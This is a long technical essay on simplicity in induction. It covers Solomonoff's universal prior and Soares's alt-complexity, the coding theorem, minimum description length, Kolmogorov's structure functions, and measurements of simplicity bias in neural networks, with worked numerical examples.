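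People often describe Solomonoff's method as settling on the shortest program that fits the data. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (2022) that this is false, and that simplicity itself should mean the combined weight of all the programs for a thing. He calls his measure alt-complexity:

alt-complexity of f = −log₂ Σ 2^(−l(p)), over all programs p that compute f.

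If f has only one program, this equals K. Two 17-bit programs count the same as one 16-bit program.

In Soares's test case, the data have ruled out every program that matters except four. One has 4 bits and predicts that the next digit is 0. The other three have 5 bits each and predict 1. The total weight is 1/16, or 2/32, for 0 and 3/32 for 1. The universal prior therefore gives 1 a probability of 3/5, although the shortest program predicts 0. The prediction of 1 has an alt-complexity of about 3.4 bits, compared with 4 bits for the prediction of 0.

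That arithmetic settles what Solomonoff's method does, but not whether "simple" ought to refer to the sum. Specialists already knew the arithmetic result, and in 2003 Hutter had compared predictions from the sum with predictions from the shortest program. Soares argues that "simple" should refer to the sum because the sum does not penalise arbitrary conventions. A program that renders a three-dimensional scene needs an origin for its coordinates, perhaps the centre of the room or one of the corners, and specifying it takes bits. If every choice leads to a similarly short program, the number of programs makes up for their extra length. Physics has many such choices, since its laws are the same for every origin and, in gauge theories, for any phase chosen separately at each point in spacetime. Soares concludes that the universe is simpler by alt-complexity than by K, and he counts this as evidence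 for alt-complexity.

But a short program can often specify a convention without writing it out bit by bit. Suppose a program contains a 100-bit field for some convention, and every setting of the field works. The 2¹⁰⁰ versions together have the same total prior weight as one program that is 100 bits shorter. An instruction to fill the field with zeros might take 20 bits, in which case K exceeds alt-complexity by about 20 bits rather than 100.

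The coding theorem generalizes this reply for programs that halt and print a finite string. If m(x) is the combined weight of all such programs for x, then K(x) and −log₂ m(x) differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2000) credits the theorem to Leonid Levin, with independent work by Chaitin.

The proof constructs the shorter program from a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and keeps a tally for each string, adding 2^(−l(p)) when a program p halts with that string as its output. Whenever a string's tally passes a new power of one half, 2⁻ᵏ, the procedure reserves an unused codeword of k + 1 bits for the string. By Kraft's inequality, the codewords never run out, because the sum of 2^(−length) over the codewords reserved for a string x is at most m(x), and the values of m add up to at most 1. A program that contains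 the shortest codeword for x can print x by repeating the procedure until that codeword is reserved. This program is longer than −log₂ m(x) only by the length of the procedure and about two bits.

In a later note, Soares accepts the constant limit but denies that it undermines his point. If the constant were 10 bits, a cluster of long programs could still have up to 1,024 times the weight of the shortest program, and he thinks our universe is nearer to that limit than to equality. The actual constant is probably larger, because it includes the length of the tallying procedure. At 300 bits, the permitted ratio would be 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The coding theorem therefore cannot settle a case like the 4-bit and 5-bit programs, where a difference of 0.6 bits reverses the prediction. Soares's evidence from physics is also inconclusive. Gauge symmetry shows that the cluster of equivalent programs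 is large, but a program that picks one gauge by a short rule might have nearly as much weight as the whole cluster.

### Continuations and functions

The coding theorem covers finite strings, but Solomonoff's method predicts continuing sequences and Soares writes about functions. The theorem's constant bound does not carry over to continuing sequences, and nobody has proved it for functions.

For continuations, the counterpart of K is Km(x), the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Levin conjectured that Km(x) stays within a constant of −log₂ M(x). Péter Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983), showing that for any constant, infinitely many strings have a larger gap between the two quantities. Levin showed in his thesis, translated as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory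 and Information Theory* (2010), that the gap is at most about twice the logarithm of the complexity, which is 40 bits for a string whose shortest program is a million bits long.

Even a small gap can make predictions badly wrong, because a prediction is a ratio of two weights. Hutter examines a predictor that replaces M(x) with 2^(−Km(x)), the weight of the shortest program alone. Program lengths are whole numbers, so every prediction is 1, 1/2, 1/4 or a smaller power of one half. If the source emits ones with probability 3/8, the predictor is off by at least 1/8 at every step. Rescaling the two predictions to sum to 1 does not fix this, because 3/8 lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and the rescaled predictions cannot take any value between those two.

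Hutter turns this into a decision problem, which can be retold with umbrellas. Suppose it rains on 40% of days, independently. Going out without an umbrella gives a loss of 1 if it rains, carrying one gives a loss of 2/3 if it stays dry, and staying at home always gives a loss of 3/8. Staying at home is best, with an expected loss of 0.375 a day against 0.4 for either alternative. But leaving the umbrella behind would be best if the probability of rain were 1/3 or less, and carrying it would be best if the probability were 1/2 or more. The shortest-program predictor's estimates always fall in one of these two ranges, so it never leads to staying at home, however much weather data it has. The full sum M converges to 40% and therefore leads to the right choice.

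The shortest program does better on deterministic sequences. Hutter shows that it gives the correct next digit less than full weight at most Km times. But without rescaling, it can also give the wrong digit full weight at the same step. For a sequence that takes 500 bits to describe, his bound allows this for the first 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

Lang explains in a footnote that the proof of the coding theorem fails for functions. When a program halts with a string, anyone can read the string and add to its tally. Bubblesort and quicksort compute the same function, but crediting both to "list sorting" requires establishing that each sorts every possible list correctly, and no general method can decide whether two programs compute the same function. Lang concludes that the commenters who told Soares the two measures agree up to a constant were probably wrong.

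A weaker limit follows from results about listing sets, because a program for a function can be converted into one that lists the function's input-output pairs, and back. In 1977 Robert Solovay proved that the shortest program for listing a set is at most about three times as long as the surprisal of hitting on the set with random input. *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov, 2023) reduces the factor from three to two. A function with an alt-complexity of 1,000 bits therefore has a program of at most about 2,000 bits, plus a small logarithmic term. No one knows whether the gap between program length and alt-complexity is always at most logarithmic. Soares conceded a constant limit on the gap, which no one has proved for the functions he was writing about.

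### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

Lang uses the universal prior to justify Occam's razor, assuming only that some program computes the world and that we know nothing about which one. Treating the program as random gives simple hypotheses more weight, and the resulting predictions converge on the truth for any computable source. Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, accepts the mathematics but doubts that simplicity explains why the predictions succeed.

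The convergence proof depends only on M giving every computable source positive weight. Any other mixture that does so has the same kind of guarantee. If the true source has weight w, the total squared error is at most ln(1/w). The predictions would still converge if a thousand bizarre sources were given the most weight. Favoring short programs makes learning faster when the true source is simple and slower when it is not, so it helps only if simple sources are in fact more common.

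Sterkenburg cites a theorem that the class of universal priors stays the same if the fair coin flips are replaced by biased ones, or by any other computable source of random input that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a program's weight depends on its proportion of heads and tails as well as on its length. The exponential penalty for length is therefore a feature of one description of the prior, and the same prior has other descriptions without it.

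Defenders can answer that 2^(−K) is still special because, as Lang points out, no rival weighting that a program can approximate from below gives any source more than a constant times the weight 2^(−K) gives it. Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must also give nearly all of them very little weight, since at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more if the weights add up to at most 1. But this argument does not determine which hypotheses get the most weight, and under the universal prior that depends on the reference machine.

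The choice of universal machine can drastically change the prior's predictions. For example, we can modify an ordinary universal machine U to make a machine V that first reads one coin flip. If the flip is heads, V prints a million ones followed by zeros forever. If it is tails, V passes the remaining flips to U. V is also universal, since every program for U works on V with one extra bit. After a million ones, the prior based on U favors another one, while the prior based on V gives at least even odds to a zero. If U's prior probability for a million ones was 1/1,000, V's odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of a zero.

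If the next digit is another one, V's strange program is eliminated, and V then predicts exactly as U does. Defenders appeal to this kind of convergence. If an ordinary change of machine adds 300 bits to K(μ), it adds only about 208 to the bound on total squared error, which is small when averaged over a long enough sequence. The reply is sound for long-run prediction from a computable source, but it doesn't help someone with a fixed amount of data decide which of two hypotheses is simpler. Sterkenburg adds that for any two universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although a computable source has zero probability of producing one.

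The weights of hypotheses are even less stable than predictions. Let source A print only zeros and source B only ones, and let source C toss a coin once and then copy A or B. Giving each of the three a weight of 1/3 leads to the same predictions as giving A and B 1/2 each and C nothing, so predictions do not determine how probable a hypothesis is. Lang, who uses an example of this form, also shows that the probability of coin flips describing a given source can change by an unbounded factor from one universal machine to another, even though M changes by at most a constant factor. Anyone arguing that the universal prior favours a certain hypothesis therefore has to specify both the weights and the machine.

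### No usable predictor is universal

The universal prior M is not computable, and no computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence, as M does. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the essential argument in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next digit at each step and choosing a digit to which it gives one half or less. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. M avoids this failure only because no program can calculate its predictions and use them to construct such a sequence.

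Defenders reply that one can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. A prediction, however, is a ratio of two such values. Approximations to this ratio converge to the right answer, but they can get worse along the way, and there is no general way to tell how close they are.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that this reply conflicts with the defence of machine dependence. Defenders say that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run, and that we can use a computable approximation because M itself is incomputable. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as M, so the two defences cannot both hold for the same predictor. An approximation that someone could run may keep the bias of its reference machine permanently.

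Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction systems, an ideal that practical methods can approach. Sterkenburg objects that every computable method already counts as an approximation to some universal prior, if we choose a machine on which that method is the first program to run and set the time limit accordingly. Advice to approximate M is therefore empty without an argument for a particular machine. Such an argument is an argument for a particular inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. He makes the same criticism of attempts to explain the success of neural networks by their resemblance to Solomonoff induction.

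A computable predictor can still keep a limited version of the guarantee. It can mix all programs up to a certain length, each with a time limit, and its total error on any source in that collection will be at most ln(1/w), where w is the source's weight in the mixture. Enlarging the collection extends the guarantee but takes more computing time. No such collection covers all computable sources, and someone must still choose the order in which to add programs.

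### The no-free-lunch theorems

No-free-lunch theorems show that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible data set has equal weight. For example, among all binary strings of 1,000 digits, each opening of 999 digits occurs twice, once followed by 0 and once by 1. Under equal weights, the earlier digits therefore provide no information about the next one, and no method can predict it better than guessing.

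*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) rejects the equal weights as "misguided" and absurd for any real-world situation. It treats Solomonoff induction as proof that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, which need not be specified. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) also presents a version of the theorem, then turns to Solomonoff's prior as a more reasonable weighting.

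The disagreement is about which measure to use. Equal weights on data sets amount to near-certainty that the world has no pattern, since hardly any long strings are compressible, even though such weights may look like an expression of ignorance. The universal prior also starts from equal weights, but it puts them on the coin flips that form the program. Ignorance alone does not favour either choice. Experience strongly favours a structured world, as Rathmanner and Hutter argue, but relying on past experience here already uses induction.

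Their reply succeeds against the claim that learning is impossible, because that claim depends on a measure that nobody has reason to accept. But a practical learner still needs an inductive bias. Putnam's construction is a no-free-lunch theorem of its own, since for every computable predictor it gives a computable sequence on which that predictor never does better than guessing.

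## Minimum description length

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed a method of statistics that keeps the idea of learning by compression but gives up the universal computer. A statistician who follows his minimum description length principle (MDL) first chooses a class of models, each of which is a probability distribution over possible data, and then selects the model H with the smallest value of

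L(H) − log₂ P(D|H).

L(H) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model H, and −log₂ P(D|H) is the surprisal of the data D under that model. Their sum is the length of a two-part code, in which a sender first transmits H and then transmits D using the code that would be optimal if H were true. A more flexible model shortens the second part but lengthens the first. For example, a polynomial with enough coefficients can fit every data point exactly, including the noise, but describing the coefficients usually takes more bits than the perfect fit saves.

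Grünwald shows in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that Shannon's code is the only reasonable choice for the second part of the code once the distribution is fixed. The code for the models is harder to justify.

### A thousand tosses of a coin

Suppose 1,000 tosses of a coin give 100 heads. The fair-coin model has no adjustable parameters and encodes the record in 1,000 bits. The alternative is a class of models with one coin for every possible probability of heads. The best-fitting model in this class has a 10% probability of heads and encodes the record in 469.0 bits.

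The receiver also has to know the bias. The best-fitting probability is always the number of heads divided by 1,000, so there are 1,001 candidates, and specifying one takes about 10 bits. The total for the biased coin is 479 bits, which is 521 fewer than for the fair coin.

Ten bits specify the bias more precisely than necessary, because 1,000 tosses are too few to distinguish a bias of 10% from one of 10.1%. If the sender may use only the 33 values 0, 1/32, 2/32, ..., 1, naming one takes 5.04 bits. The value nearest 10% is 3/32, and encoding the record with it takes 469.32 bits, for a total of 474.4. In general, the best spacing for n tosses is around 1/√n, so each parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits.

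That five-bit difference can change the conclusion in a close case. If the coin had landed heads 450 times, the best biased coin would save 7.2 bits over the fair one. A statistician using the 10-bit code would keep the fair coin, and one using the 5-bit code would reject it.

Richer classes need more bits to describe their parameters. In a Markov chain of order k, the probability of heads depends on the last k tosses, so the chain has 2ᵏ parameters. At about 10 bits each, a chain of order one needs 20 bits and a chain of order five about 319. If these bits weren't counted, the shortest description would always come from a chain of order 999 that gives the observed record a probability of 1.

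Grünwald reports a theorem that if some Markov chain generated the data, almost any code for the chains will eventually lead MDL to that chain, as long as the code stays the same for every sample size. How much data this takes depends on the code, and the two-part formula allows a code that gives one favourite bias a one-bit codeword and every other bias a codeword of a thousand bits or more.

### One code for the whole class

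Rissanen and others later dealt with this by giving the whole class of models one code, so that the sender no longer describes any single model. Such a code can be constructed in several ways.

A Bayesian mixture code averages the probability of the data over all the models in the class, using weights that the code's designer must choose. This weighted sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so the code is never longer than a two-part code with the same weights. If every bias from 0 to 1 has equal weight, each possible number of heads has a probability of 1/1,001, shared equally among the records with that number. The record with 100 heads then takes 10.0 + 464.4 = 474.4 bits. Stating the number of heads and then the record's position in a list of all records with that number takes the same number of bits, so here the probabilistic code and a purely combinatorial one have the same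 length.

The normalised maximum likelihood code removes that choice as well. For two tosses, the coin that best fits each outcome gives two heads a probability of 1, two tails a probability of 1, and each of the two mixed outcomes a probability of 1/4. These add up to 2.5, so no code can match the best fit on every outcome. Dividing by 2.5 gives proper probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and makes the code for every outcome log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3, bits longer than it would be under its own best-fitting coin. For 1,000 tosses, the sum is about 40.3 and the extra length is 5.3 bits, so the record with 100 heads takes 474.3 bits. No other code has a smaller extra length in the worst case.

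Grünwald interprets the extra code length as the logarithm of the number of models in the class that could be distinguished using the data. A thousand coin tosses are enough to distinguish about 40 biases. Counting parameters is a poor substitute for this. Stevens's and Fechner's formulas in psychophysics both relate the intensity of a stimulus to how strong it feels, and each has two free parameters. When Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated small samples from Fechner's formula, Stevens's formula fitted them better in 67% of cases. Stevens's formula can fit more patterns, so MDL adds more to its code length.

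Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") encodes each item with a model fitted to the earlier ones. After m tosses with h heads, let the estimated probability of heads be (h + ½)/(m + 1). The first toss then takes 1 bit. If it lands tails, the estimate falls to 1/4, so another tail would take 0.4 bits and a head would take 2. The receiver decodes each toss and makes the same update, so the sender doesn't need to transmit a bias. The total for 100 heads is again 474.3 bits, whatever their order. The added halves are needed because the raw frequency would assign probability zero to the first head after a run of tails, and no finite codeword could encode that head. Grünwald and Roos (2019) note in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that, with this estimator, the prequential code for coins coincides exactly with a mixture code weighted by Jeffreys' prior.

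Prequential coding is especially useful for neural networks. A two-part code would have to round every weight to some precision, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two parts. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used prequential coding for the labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The 60,000 training labels take about 199,000 bits if all ten digits are treated as equally likely. They took only 4,100 bits, about 2% of that, with a network that was retrained at intervals on the labels already sent.

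That figure leaves out the learning procedure, which sender and receiver have to share: the network's architecture, its starting weights and the rule for updating them. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) shows that the prequential length is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data only if the length of a program for the learner is added. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) accordingly treats the total as information relative to a learning algorithm. Prequential coding thus replaces the arbitrary code for models with a choice of learner. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the trained model's share of the total by plotting the code length of each successive item and taking the area under the curve that lies above its final level.

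Normalised maximum likelihood has limitations too. For a bell curve whose mean can be any number, the sum that should normalise the probabilities is infinite. The statistician then has to add what Grünwald and Roos call a luckiness function, which determines the kinds of data on which the method does well with a small sample. Comparing infinitely many classes also requires a code for the classes. Grünwald concedes that this brings back some arbitrariness, though far less than a free choice of code for every model.

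### MDL and the shortest program

MDL measures data by surprisal, relative to a class that somebody chose and whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Kolmogorov complexity appears when the class grows to include every computable distribution P and the length of the shortest program for P serves as its description length. This is "ideal" MDL, which minimises

K(P) − log₂ P(D).

The minimum equals K(D) up to a constant. It can't be much lower because of the inequality between K and surprisal, and it isn't much higher because P can be the distribution that gives D a probability of 1. *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) derives Rissanen's principle from Solomonoff's method as a computable approximation to it. Kolmogorov's 1965 paper inspired Rissanen, but Chris Wallace had developed a closely related method, minimum message length, by 1968 without knowing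 about Kolmogorov complexity.

MDL differs from finding the shortest program in several ways besides being computable. A short program can generate the first 1,000 binary digits of π, but a statistician whose model class contains only coin flips will encode them in about 1,000 bits and select the fair coin. This is not a mistake by MDL's standards, because "noise" in MDL means whatever the chosen class fails to compress, and another class may compress it very well.

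Using K in place of MDL also loses precision. After 450 heads, the description lengths for a fair and a biased coin differed by fewer than 10 bits. MDL can use such a small difference because the model class and the code are fixed. Program lengths are fixed only up to a constant that can be hundreds of bits, so the same comparison using K would depend on the reference machine.

The most serious loss is the distinction between the model and the noise. The distribution that gives D a probability of 1 reaches the minimum of ideal MDL, even though it has only memorised the data and predicts nothing. If D is a typical record of fair tosses, the fair coin also reaches the minimum, up to a small error. The length of the shortest program is the same in both cases, so a statistician cannot use it to choose between them. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*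 (Vitányi and Li, 2000) restricts ideal MDL to cases in which the data are random relative to every hypothesis under consideration and the hypotheses are themselves random relative to the universal prior.

Grünwald denies that MDL assumes a simple world, an idea the gloss also encourages. In his view, preferring simple models is a strategy for small samples, and a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false. If the data follow an exponential curve plus noise, MDL applied to polynomials will select a low degree at first and higher degrees as data accumulate. With high probability, the selected polynomials converge on the exponential curve over any fixed interval the data cover. The low degree was a sensible early choice even though no polynomial is correct.

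### When every model is wrong

Rissanen thought it was a mistake to assume that any distribution in the class had generated the data, and part of MDL's guarantee does not need that assumption. For every possible record of 1,000 tosses, the normalised maximum likelihood code length is within 5.3 bits of the code length under the coin bias that fits the record best. This holds whether the record came from a coin, the digits of π or an adversary. The guarantee is only relative to the best-fitting coin, and it covers only the data already encoded.

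MDL may predict new data poorly if the true distribution is outside the class. When the true distribution is in the class, any given rival has a chance of at most 2⁻ᵏ of encoding the data in k fewer bits, and the proofs that MDL finds the truth rely on this limit. When it is outside, the limit may not hold for the best available approximation. Suppose a fair coin produces the data but the class contains only coins with a 40% and a 70% chance of heads. The 40% coin is the better approximation. If it were the true one, the 70% coin would have less than one chance in 130,000 of encoding the data in at least 17 fewer bits. But 65 heads in 100 tosses are enough for the 70% coin to do so, and a fair coin lands heads at least that often about once in 570 tries.

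Such accidents stop mattering as the data grow when there are only two models, but with infinitely many wrong models, one or another can be ahead at every sample size. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a classification problem in which MDL's error rate stays above the best achievable rate by a fixed margin, however much data it has, and Bayesian inference fails on the same problem.

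Their example was artificial, but Grünwald and Roos report that later work found the same failure in ordinary linear regression, and that a 2016 thesis found it in some real data sets. If the number of classes is finite, MDL eventually settles on the best one, but before that it may choose arbitrarily bad ones at fairly large sample sizes. One repair is to multiply every surprisal by a factor below 1, so that the data count for less relative to the length of the model's description. Standard MDL cannot learn the right factor from the data, so finding it requires a separate procedure.

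### Structure and noise

Kolmogorov had proposed a way to separate structure from noise in 1974, four years before Rissanen's paper. His models are finite sets, so his proposal combines program length with combinatorial information. For a string x and a budget of α bits, find the smallest set that contains x and that a program of at most α bits can list. The structure function gives the base-2 logarithm of that set's size for every budget:

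h(α) = min log₂ |S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

Take a typical string of 1,000 digits with exactly 100 ones, and let a be the number of bits needed to state the length and give some fixed instructions.

| What the program specifies | Bits in the program | log₂ of the set's size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length | a | 1,000 | a + 1,000 |
| Also the number of ones | a + 10 | 464 | a + 474 |
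| Also 200 bits of the string's position in the list | a + 210 | 264 | a + 474 |
| The whole string | a + 474 | 0 | a + 474 |

Specifying the number of ones adds ten bits to the program and removes 536 from the rest of the description. Each further bit in the program only halves the set, so the total length stays at about K(x). The program in the second row therefore contains all the structure in x, and the programs below it also include some of the noise.

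The sophistication of x is the number of bits in the program at that turning point. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) defines it as the smallest K(S) among the sets that contain x and satisfy

K(S) + log₂ |S| ≤ K(x) + c,

where c is a small allowance. A thousand zeros and the opening digits of π have low sophistication, because a short program can list a set that contains nothing else. A typical record of fair coin tosses has low sophistication too, since the set of all 1,000-digit strings already accounts for it. K places that record far above the other two, but almost all of its bits are noise.

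A model can be true and still explain the data badly. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, imagine 100,000 tosses of a fair coin that all land the same way. A method that answered "a fair coin" would be correct about the source but still a bad method, because the record is very untypical of fair coins. They prove that, for any limit on model complexity, the set that gives the data string x the shortest two-part code is also the one for which x is most typical, up to small errors. This holds with certainty, even if the true source exceeds the limit. The result is consistent with the failures of MDL under wrong models, because those failures concern future data and typicality concerns only the string already observed.

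Strings of high sophistication exist, and *Meaningful Information* covers the extreme case, in which all of a string's information is structure and none of it is noise. But simple sources rarely produce them. A source seldom emits a string much simpler than its surprisal, so a simple source is almost always a good explanation of the strings it emits, which gives them low sophistication. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, regard it as a philosophical question whether highly sophisticated strings occur in the real world.

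The definition is also sensitive to the allowance c. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that a slight increase in c can cut the sophistication of some strings to about an eighth of its value. A variant called coarse sophistication avoids this by adding the allowance to the score as a penalty.

Even with a stable definition, nobody could prove that a particular string is highly sophisticated. The set containing only x always meets the condition, provided c covers a few fixed instructions, so the sophistication of x is at most K(x) plus a constant. A proof of high sophistication would therefore also prove that K(x) is high. Chaitin showed that for any consistent system of axioms there is a number k, roughly the length of a program that lists the system's theorems, such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than k" for any specific x. The argument is the same one that shows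 no program can compute K, except that the short program searches through proofs instead of calculating K. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), nearly all strings of 6,000 bits have a complexity above 5,000, but the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove this for any of them.

Low sophistication can be just as hard to establish. To show that a record of coin tosses has no structure beyond its length, one must show that K(x) is close to the number of tosses, which again requires a lower bound on K(x). *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of structure for observers with limited computing time that can be estimated from the training curves of neural networks.

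## What simplicity means for a trained neural network

A neural network computes a function that depends on numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error on a few examples. Large networks have enough weights to memorise randomly labelled images, so a vast number of functions fit any ordinary training set. Most of these functions do no better than guessing on new inputs, but trained networks usually do much better, so they must have a strong inductive bias.

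Many researchers describe this as a bias towards simplicity. A statistician using MDL would state the bias as a code for functions, but nobody chooses such a code when training a network, so researchers have to measure the bias. Their most direct measurements have been of a probability.

### How often random weights produce a function

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied networks before any training. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come up more often than others when the weights are random.

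For a very small network, one can count the settings. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* does this for a perceptron, a network with a single layer. Its seven weights and one threshold take 3 bits each, so there are 2²⁴ settings. If 2¹⁰ of them computed a particular function, a random draw would produce that function with probability 2⁻¹⁴, a surprisal of 14 bits.

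Valle Pérez and colleagues used a larger network, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. A function assigns a binary output to each of the 128 input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In up to ten billion draws, some functions came up again and again, whereas if all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common one came up in about 1% of the draws. If that rule holds for every rank, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws are enough to confirm only about the first ten.

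To see whether the common functions were simple, the researchers wrote each one as a string of 128 digits and estimated its complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure. This comes from a method of file compression and depends on how many new patterns appear as one reads the string. All the high-probability functions had low complexity by this measure. The result agrees with an upper limit that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived from algorithmic information theory:

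P(f) ≤ 2^(−aC(f) + b),

where C(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The limit resembles the coding theorem, but it works in one direction only. It stops complex functions from being common, while simple functions may still be rare. It also doesn't prove that a network has any bias at all, so that remains a question for experiment.

### How strong the bias has to be

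Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions. They kept the 128 inputs but used ten layers of 40 units with an S-shaped response called tanh. In such a network, drawing the weights from a wider distribution makes complex functions more common. They compared a standard deviation of 1, which gives a strong bias, with a standard deviation of 8, which gives a weaker one.

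They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples exactly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones on simple target functions, but both kinds did poorly on very complex targets.

Even the weak bias gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was too little to make up for how many complex functions there are. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so if each function's probability halves with each bit, all levels of complexity are about equally likely. The strongly biased network was close to this balance. If the probability instead falls only as 2^(−0.8K), where K is the estimated complexity, the functions at 100 bits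 have a combined probability 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, times that of the functions at 10 bits. A random draw is then nearly always complex, even though each simple function is far more probable than each complex one, just as a biased source almost never emits its single most probable string.

The training data narrow the choice further, because a function that is often wrong is unlikely to fit them all. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a probability of 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%, of fitting 64 random examples. For one that is wrong on half of inputs, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Mingard and colleagues multiplied probabilities of this kind by the frequencies from random weights, and the result captured the main trends in what trained networks learned over 1,000 random starts and training sets.

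In another test, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit past the target's complexity, the random learner's errors increased steadily. The strongly biased network's errors hardly changed, because it seldom learned the extra functions.

### Is this the universal prior?

These experiments measure the share of weight settings that give a function, under a distribution of weights that the researchers chose. That share can explain successful learning without any reference to complexity, as a theorem used by Valle Pérez and colleagues shows. Suppose a learner draws random weights until it finds a setting that fits all m training examples. With 95% confidence, its expected error rate ε on new inputs satisfies

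−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(40m)) / (m − 1),

where P is the probability that random weights fit all the examples. If random weights fit 1,001 yes-or-no examples with a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the error rate is at most about 14%. If the network made every labelling equally likely, P would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹ and the limit would be 51%, which is no better than guessing.

Mingard and colleagues call their Lempel-Ziv measure a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity and suggest exploring links with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg objects that treating the network's prior as a proxy for the universal prior "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". Every probability distribution corresponds to some code, so every learner favours what is simple by some standard. He accepts that a match with a popular compression method may be significant, but the network's prior, like any computable substitute, lacks the universal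 prior's guarantees. He sees finding the network's bias as the start of an explanation, with the next step being to learn which kinds of data suit that bias.

The objection is stronger because the functions in these experiments are only 128 bits long, so K cannot rank them until someone picks a reference machine. The Lempel-Ziv measure can rank them because it is one fixed procedure, but it misses any regularity that doesn't show up as repeated patterns, such as the one behind the digits of π. Evidence about K in particular would have to show that networks favour functions with short programs even when Lempel-Ziv compression finds no repeated patterns in them.

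Valle Pérez and colleagues write that there is "nothing fundamental" about their choice of measure, since others also correlate with probability. These include the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function and the function's sensitivity, meaning how often the answer changes when one input flips. But measures of simplicity can disagree sharply. The parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, has a very short program, yet no function is more sensitive, because flipping any input changes the answer. For networks that classify images, Mingard and colleagues instead measured how densely the boundaries between categories are packed. They again found that a weaker bias goes with more errors, this time on sets of 1,000 handwritten digits, but they were using a different definition of "simple" from the one used for the 128-digit strings.

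In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend a larger role for Solomonoff's theory. They concede that any prior can count as a simplicity bias. They propose replacing absolute simplicity with accessibility, measured by the length of the shortest program that can produce something using everything the learner already has. *Hamlet* is a long text, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with one short command. They prove that a Solomonoff predictor with access to everything the learner has can do worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data.

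Ebtekar and colleagues think that frontier AI systems roughly approximate this ideal, and note that leading designs are moving towards general computation. They may be right about systems that can reason for many steps. But the Boolean networks are poor evidence for their view, because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers and cannot run arbitrary programs.

### The volume of good weights

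For a network with billions of weights, no feasible number of random draws would include a setting of the weights that fits the data. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead starts from a setting that minimises the loss, which is the average surprisal of the data under the network's predictions. It then considers the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, that volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient, and a lower λ means a simpler solution.

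A network with only two weights, x and y, is enough to show the possibilities:

| Loss above the minimum | Weights within ε of the minimum | λ | Effect on the volume of dividing ε by 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | a disc | 1 | 10,000 times smaller |
| x² | a strip, because y has no effect | 1/2 | 100 times smaller |
| x⁴ | a strip with a flatter floor | 1/4 | 10 times smaller |

Each time ε is halved, it takes λ more bits to pick out the region from the whole space of weights. A solution with a low λ therefore tolerates imprecise weights. When every weight has a separate effect, as in the first row, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks are highly redundant, so their λ can be much lower.

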